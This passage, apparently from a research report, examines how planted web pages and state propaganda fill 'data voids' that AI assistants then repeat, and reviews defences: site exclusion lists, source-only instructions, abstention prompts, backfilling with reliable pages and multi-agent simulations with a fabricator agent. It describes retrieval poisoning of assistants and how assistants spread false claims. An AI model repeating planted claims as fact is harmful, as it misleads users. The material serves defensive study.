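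Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* describes how Google removed another cue, the special display it gave fact checks in search results, without warning the organisations that write the fact checks.

### Probing assistants and blocking sites

Other organisations can look for gaps without Google's help. *Datavoidant* (Flores-Saviaga, Feng and Savage, 2022) describes a tool for independent journalists who serve underrepresented communities. It uses machine learning to show them which political topics lack coverage on social media, so that they can write about them. The 22 journalists who tried it said that it helped them understand the situation faster. The study tested the interface, so it doesn't show how many gaps the tool missed or how many of its alarms were false. But a journalist can dismiss a false alarm before any reader sees a warning.

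GDI has since automated a different kind of monitoring, which turns neglected claims from Kremlin-aligned sites into questions and asks the assistants each one several times. This method can't find a void that is still empty, because it relies on claims already published on sites GDI watches. Unlike a count of articles, it shows what users would read.

A single check could have been badly misleading, because Mistral answered differently each of the eight times GDI asked whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. Some answers reported no evidence for the claim, and others stated it as fact. GDI also had to examine the text of the answers instead of only counting links, because Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations.

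GDI proposes that assistants ignore every site on an exclusion list, which would grow as analysts attribute more sites to hostile states. The list would take few resources to run and should cause few false alarms if the analysts are careful. In GDI's own test, however, it did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the false claims.

The main limitation is that the list contains websites rather than claims. Somebody can publish the same claim on a new site, and the list won't help until an analyst has found and attributed that site. The imitation of The Daily Aus appeared on the day of the Bondi attack, and Grok was repeating its story within hours. A list of state-controlled sites would also leave out fraudsters and companies that promote themselves.

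Public posting sites are harder still, because blocking one removes honest posts along with false ones. Google's policy on sites that lend their reputation to outside content exempts forums and comment sections for similar reasons. Search Engine Journal notes that a planted recommendation can appear in a comment on a legitimate community page, which makes the policy on manipulating AI answers hard to enforce. Google could rely less on such pages without blocking them, and The Verge (2024) reports that Google limited user-written content in AI summaries after one suggested putting glue on pizza. But Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that Google's AI features gave forums and social posts the same authority as medical institutions.

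A list also has no effect if companies don't apply it. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders investigation in which most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned outlets. Assistants can also keep citing pages that have been deleted, so they would have to check the list when they write an answer, not only when a search engine collects pages.

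### Telling a model to stay within its sources

An assistant could also warn users itself, but only 26.8% of the answers with planted content in the 56-claim experiment included a warning. In some situations, a simple instruction can make a model much more careful. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, but the material answers only the first two.

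Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% (140 of 196) of the parts that the material didn't cover. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. The rate fell to zero for Claude and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1. Llama also became slightly too cautious, failing to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

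The pilot used only 30 cases, all written by one person, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When Mohammadi used a stronger model as the judge, Claude's rate rose from zero to 2%. The stronger judge also found added claims in 17% of the parts Claude was supposed to answer. These were often exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into "no".

Automated monitoring can also misjudge such answers. Mohammadi tested RAGAS faithfulness, a standard measure of whether an answer sticks to its sources, on 20 answers. None received a perfect score, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean, partly because the measure counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A company that used this measure to find bad answers could discourage good ones.

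The instruction works when the material is incomplete but accurate, but it doesn't help when the material is planted, because a planted page can cover the question completely. If a supplement seller's pages describe Ulvexa as safe for children, an assistant that answers only from those pages will repeat the claim while following its instructions. The instruction may even make things worse, because it requires the model to set aside knowledge that could expose the false claim. For example, a model that knows the skin-type scale ends at VI might otherwise doubt a bixonimania study that reports results for type Z.

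Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this difference on three small models. Told not to answer without enough evidence, they reliably held back when the evidence was missing. When an altered passage supported a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error:

0.416 × 0.63 ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of all the misleading questions produced the planted answer. Adding a check for conflicts reduced the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also rejected many correct answers. A separate program that verified answers kept more of the correct ones, but it failed when the model had already learned the same falsehood. In a data void, the retrieved pages may all agree, so a conflict check would detect nothing.

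A more promising instruction would have the model state where its material came from and how many independent sources support the claim. Claude did this for Volnoye, noting that every report it found cited Russia's Defence Ministry. The wording of a warning also matters. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited the Pravda network without using it to support a false claim. Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's stories as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which makes a fabrication sound like one side of a real dispute.

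### Minority and emerging views

All these methods treat a lack of established sources as a reason for doubt, but a true claim may also lack them if it is new or concerns people whom large outlets ignore. Suppose only a small community newspaper reports that a local well is polluted. A filter could mistake its article for a planted page and hide it, leaving the people who most need the information with even less of it.

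An assistant could instead tell the user about the polluted well and warn that only one local newspaper has reported it. This is clearly better than hiding the report, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If warnings about unfamiliar sources reduce trust in accurate ones, most of that loss will fall on small newspapers.

Another reply is to judge sites by their practices rather than their opinions. Google's spam policies mostly do this, targeting tactics such as copying other sites or mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings. Openly publishing an unpopular opinion doesn't break those rules. But someone still has to judge a page's purpose, and a new site has no track record to help with that. Google lets some site owners ask for another review, which helps only if they know they have lost their place in search results. If AI companies are quietly dropping names from answers, as Ray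 suspects, the people affected may never find out.

Doing nothing would also leave minorities exposed, because manipulators use the same gaps. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues built their tool because a lack of political information had helped disinformation spread in underrepresented communities. The tool alerts journalists who serve those communities, so the response to a lack of coverage is to report on the topic rather than hide the few pages that exist.

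Companies that do filter should measure false alarms separately for small outlets and languages, because an average can hide the damage. Suppose 2% of honest pages come from minority outlets, and a filter wrongly blocks 40% of those pages but only 1% of the others:

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.018

The company would report a false-alarm rate of just 1.8%, even though its filter had blocked two-fifths of everything the minority outlets published.

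## Filling gaps with reliable content

A warning can make users more careful, but it doesn't answer their question. Backfilling, or publishing reliable material on a question that lacks it, could give them an answer. Defenders should judge backfilling by whether AI answers change, because a page can't protect people who ask an AI assistant if no assistant retrieves it.

No published experiment appears to have tested gap-filling on live assistants by adding reliable content to some gaps at random and leaving others empty. The evidence comes from a model of competing web pages, a simulation with AI agents, and experiments on Wikipedia that measured other outcomes.

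### Competing for the same search

Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, modelled backfilling as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator" who want their own pages to rank first for the same search. Each has a fixed stock of pages and publishes one per turn. A simulated search engine scores every page by averaging how well it matches the search and its PageRank, which measures a page's influence from the links leading to it. Each side's visibility is then:

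visibility = sum of 1 / rank, over all of that side's pages

A side with pages in first and fourth place has a visibility of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. That is higher than the visibility of a side with pages in second, third and fifth place, which is about 1.03.

To make a void, the researchers took pairs of opposing subjects on Wikipedia, removed the articles that linked to only one of the two, and let the players add them back. They arbitrarily chose which side to call the disinformer, so neither side's pages were actually false.

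| Disinformer | Mitigator | Pages | Final visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative language | Procedural language | 32 and 39 | 3.04 and 1.36 |
| Optimism | Pessimism | 119 and 133 | 3.42 and 2.69 |
| Rationalism | Empiricism | 58 and 117 | 3.04 and 2.70 |
| Classical economics | Keynesian economics | 240 and 90 | 1.41 and 4.97 |

In all four contests, the side with fewer pages ended up more visible. Four contests are too few to suggest that having fewer pages helps, but they show that a mitigator can publish twice as much as the disinformer and still lose.

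The mitigator could publish pages in random order, publish the most influential first (the "greedy" strategy), or weigh influence against cost. Both sides eventually publish everything, so the order affects only who leads in the meantime. In the first half of the game, the greedy strategy beat the others 95% of the time. That early lead could matter a great deal when most people search in the first hours after a story breaks.

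Weighing influence against cost was less effective but cheaper at first, and Mannino and colleagues recommend it for small budgets. They set a page's cost at *e* to the power of its PageRank, which runs from 0 to 1, so the most influential page costs only 2.7 times as much as the least influential. Getting an article into a national newspaper is surely much more than 2.7 times as hard as writing a blog post, so the model probably understates the cost of the greedy strategy.

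Search engines also answer questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Google launched its own in 2012 with data from Wikipedia, according to Assembly Fellowship (2020). In a second game, the players added facts to an open knowledge graph to support competing answers to a question, such as *Argo* or *The Town* for a film directed by Ben Affleck. Choosing the most relevant facts first usually helped, but the facts available to each side mattered more. In two of the four contests, the mitigator could barely overtake the disinformer, whatever strategy it used.

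The researchers also applied the web game to a real case. In mid-2017, conspiracy theorists began promoting the name Nellie Ohr to discredit the investigation into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. There was little about her online. Date-limited Google searches, which only approximate what people saw at the time, suggest that pages promoting the theory filled the results first. Debunking pages followed, and the results took about two years to settle. In the simulation, the debunkers would have led for more of the early turns if their most influential pages had come first. Their actual order did about as well as a random one, which the researchers attribute to a lack of coordination. In a 2025 summary of the work, Mannino and colleagues advise mitigators to form consortia, link to one another's pages and seek the support of influential sites.

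The advice about influential sites probably applies to AI assistants too, since the choice of site mattered most in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. The visibility formula is less useful, because assistants often cite pages outside Google's top ten. An assistant that reads five pages may also give the fifth as much weight as the first, or present a fabrication and its correction as two sides of a dispute. A mitigator could therefore outrank the fabrication in search results without correcting the assistant's answer.

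### Corrections among AI agents

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on AI models in a simulation. Six AI agents discussed an invented claim for ten rounds, and one of them, the fabricator, had instructions to promote it. In each round, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. The fabricator and any honest agent that accepted the claim also published articles supporting it, which the others could find in later searches.

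The 540 claims ranged from a plausible new Xiaomi wristband to a paper that identified the largest prime number. The simulated web started with 1,618 background pages on related subjects, none of which mentioned the invented things.

When the researchers simply asked the ten models about the claims, acceptance ranged from 0% to 9.1%. After ten rounds, the honest agents' acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message one another. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the claims 35.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 50.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.1% and Qwen3-32B 94.5%. The Qwen models accepted more of the claims about commerce (98.1%) than about mathematics (72.4%), perhaps because new products appear all the time.

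Published articles had far more influence than conversation. Agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B accepted the claims 85.0% of the time when they could only search, and 27.5% when they could only talk. In another test, a single false article among ten search results led to 88.1% acceptance. The other nine pages covered the general subject but not the claim, and gave almost no protection. Reliable content meant to fill a gap therefore has to answer the specific question.

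Withdrawing the fabricator halfway through changed acceptance by at most 0.8 percentage points in the two small models the researchers tested. The false articles were still online, and the agents still had their memories.

The researchers then compared four defences, all on Qwen3-8B:

| Defence | Honest agents accepting | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
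| "Official source" label on background pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refutation article, after the claim had spread | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Fact-check notice to every agent, after the claim had spread | 27.8% | 10.9% |

A single refutation reduced acceptance by about a third. By then, the fabricator had published five articles and the honest agents up to 25, so one reliable page can help even when false pages greatly outnumber it. The notice worked about twice as well because it reached every agent, whether or not a search found it. Only the company that runs an assistant could send a similar notice.

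The "official" label hardly helped, presumably because none of the labelled pages mentioned the claim.

These figures probably don't carry over directly to commercial assistants. Qwen3-8B was far more easily misled than Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. The refutations were also easy to find, because the agents searched for the exact wording of the claim and every refutation repeated that wording.

The quality of the writing may matter too. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 47.2% of claims when the fabricator was also Claude Opus 5, but only 10.0% of a 100-claim sample when the fabricator was Qwen3-8B. Better refutations might likewise have more effect than the ones in this test, which a fairly small model wrote.

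The most important gap is that Yu and colleagues added refutations only after the claims had spread, whereas the main appeal of backfilling is that reliable material could be in place before they do. One agent's behaviour suggests that being early helps. It withheld judgement on Project Bindweed, an invented Amazon division, while only one article mentioned it. A round later, it found a second article, mistook it for independent confirmation, and accepted the claim.

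### What new Wikipedia articles have changed

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran the kind of experiment needed to test backfilling. They commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics missing from Wikipedia, uploaded a random half, and held back the rest for comparison. Over the following months, the wording of journal articles moved closer to that of the uploaded articles, relative to the ones held back. The shift was equivalent to about one meaningful word in 830, which is small per paper but extended across a large literature.

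These were gaps in Wikipedia rather than data voids. The topics came from university textbooks and courses, and Thompson and Hanley found an average of 858 journal articles on each uploaded topic. A true void is harder for Wikipedia to fill because its editors expect articles to rest on reliable published sources, which someone else has to publish first.

Thompson and Hanley's second round shows that reader demand matters. They commissioned 45 articles on econometrics, but these had too few readers for the experiment to detect an effect. The chemistry pages drew more than 30 times as many views.

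Filling gaps can also change what people do. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) describes an experiment in which economists improved Wikipedia articles about randomly chosen small European cities. Tourism to those cities increased relative to tourism to cities whose articles they left alone.

The closest evidence for AI answers is that errors fell after Full Fact published its corrections, but Full Fact had no comparison group. Comparing claims that have many fact checks with claims that have few would not solve this problem. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) included both older, well-documented claims and newer ones with fewer fact checks, but the older claims had also had more time to enter models' training data.

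The planted pages offer some indirect evidence that filling gaps with reliable content would work. If an assistant will use a single page about an invented startup, it will probably also use a single accurate page on a neglected question. But the planted pages had little or no competition, so they don't show what happens when a true page and a false one answer the same question.

The University of Exeter's *UK-US research project launched* describes a project that may help. The researchers, including the sociologist Francesca Tripodi, plan to study how Wikipedia and AI tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity influence each other.

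A direct test could copy the chemistry experiment. Defenders would list questions that assistants can't answer, publish pages on a random half, and ask all the questions repeatedly before and after. They could fill the other half once the test was over, as Thompson and Hanley did. Suppose that correct answers rose to 60% of the filled questions but only 30% of the unfilled ones, with 21 questions in each group. The standard error of the difference would be:

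√(0.6 × 0.4 / 21 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 21) ≈ 0.15

The 30-point difference would be about twice the standard error, so an experiment of this size could barely detect even a large effect. Repeating each question would make the result for that question more precise, but finding out whether the overall result applies generally would require more questions.

### What to publish, and when

Preparing pages for scheduled events, such as elections, is probably the best use of defenders' effort. It gives writers time to check the facts and search engines time to index the pages, and defenders can confirm before the event that assistants use them. These pages can address recurring election rumours, but not a name that somebody invents on election day.

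Officials need to make statements quickly after sudden events, but they often address only the obvious question. To fill the gap after the Bondi Beach attack, they would also have had to notice the invented name Edward Crabtree and say specifically that it was false.

An official page can also be wrong. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to falsely claim that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out. Defenders therefore need independent sources on the same question, and should periodically check that the official one is still accurate.

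Local-language reporting matters most where propagandists publish in a language that few independent outlets use. But it doesn't guarantee a good answer from an AI assistant, as Copilot's mistake in Danish about the invented pilot showed. Assistants also draw on sources in other languages, so a denial may need to appear in English and neighbouring languages too. Machine translation makes this cheap, but the Greenlandic Wikipedia shows why a fluent speaker has to check the result.

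Corrections that use the rumour's wording match the gap most closely, and they may avoid the risk that clean training data strengthens a backdoor. But targeting the exact rumour is sometimes too narrow, as with the faked videos of singers in Armenia, so a correction should answer both the rumour and the plain question behind it.

### Objections

A correction can introduce people to a false claim they had never heard. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) describes one precaution, the "truth sandwich", in which writers put facts before and after the claim and keep the claim out of the headline and introduction. An AI assistant can still find the claim's wording further down the page.

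How widely a publisher promotes a correction may matter more than how the correction is structured. Suppose 1,000 people ask assistants about a rumour and a correction fixes 30% of the answers, which helps 300 people. If a newspaper also promotes the correction to 100,000 readers who had never heard the rumour, and 1% of them come to believe the rumour, the promotion misleads 1,000 people. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it may be better to publish a correction without advertising it while the rumour is still obscure. Most people who then see the correction through an assistant will already have asked about the rumour.

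Another objection is that attackers can coin new terms faster than anyone can answer them. In an earlier test, one marketing service charged $14 for 13 planted posts. At that price per term, an attacker would spend $1,400 on a hundred invented terms. If one carefully researched page costs $500, a defender would spend $50,000 answering them all.

An invented term does little harm until people search for it, and creating that demand is harder than publishing posts. In Data & Society's essay, boyd recalls that early manipulators tried to build an ecology around new terms instead of sending people to one website. Defenders can save money by waiting until searches for a term start to rise, but this leaves the first people to ask unprotected. Waiting works worst for fraud, where even a few victims can make an attack profitable.

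Publishers also have limited budgets, and AI answers may be shrinking them. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Volunteer effort may be falling too. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch, editing and viewing fell more for new, popular articles that overlapped with its answers than for articles that didn't.

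A page can correct thousands of AI answers while receiving hardly any visits, which is a problem for anyone who funds backfilling through advertising. Funders who want the gaps filled may have to pay for correct answers instead of page views.

### Where a limited budget does the most good

The ranking formula estimates how much harm each gap could cause, but a defender still has to decide how many to fill. Suppose a defender has $10,000 and faces ten gaps with a total expected harm of 1,000 units. The worst gap accounts for 400, the second worst for 200, and the other eight for 50 each.

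A quick page on a small site costs $1,000 and prevents 20% of the harm from one gap. For $5,000, the defender can pay for original reporting, publication on an established site and regular updates, which together prevent 60%.

Ten quick pages: 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 units prevented

Two thorough pages on the top gaps: 0.60 × 600 = 360 units prevented

Concentrating on the top two gaps prevents nearly twice as much harm as spreading the money across all ten. If all ten gaps were equally harmful, the two thorough pages would prevent only 0.60 × 200 = 120 units, and spreading the money would be better. At these prices, concentrating prevents more harm whenever the two chosen gaps account for more than a third of the total.

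The ranking doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose it identifies the two worst gaps with probability *p* and otherwise does no better than picking two at random, which would cover 20% of the harm on average. Concentrating is then better if:

0.60*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 1/3, or *p* > 1/3

The result depends more on how well quick pages work. If each prevented 40% of the harm, ten of them would prevent 400 units, more than the two thorough pages would. If assistants never retrieved them, as happened with every low-visibility page in the 56-claim experiment, they would prevent nothing. A defender can test this by publishing two or three quick pages and checking whether answers change before writing the rest.

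The example also assumes that every gap is already on the list. Defenders should keep part of the budget for claims that nobody could have listed in advance, such as those about a dead pilot or an invented hero.
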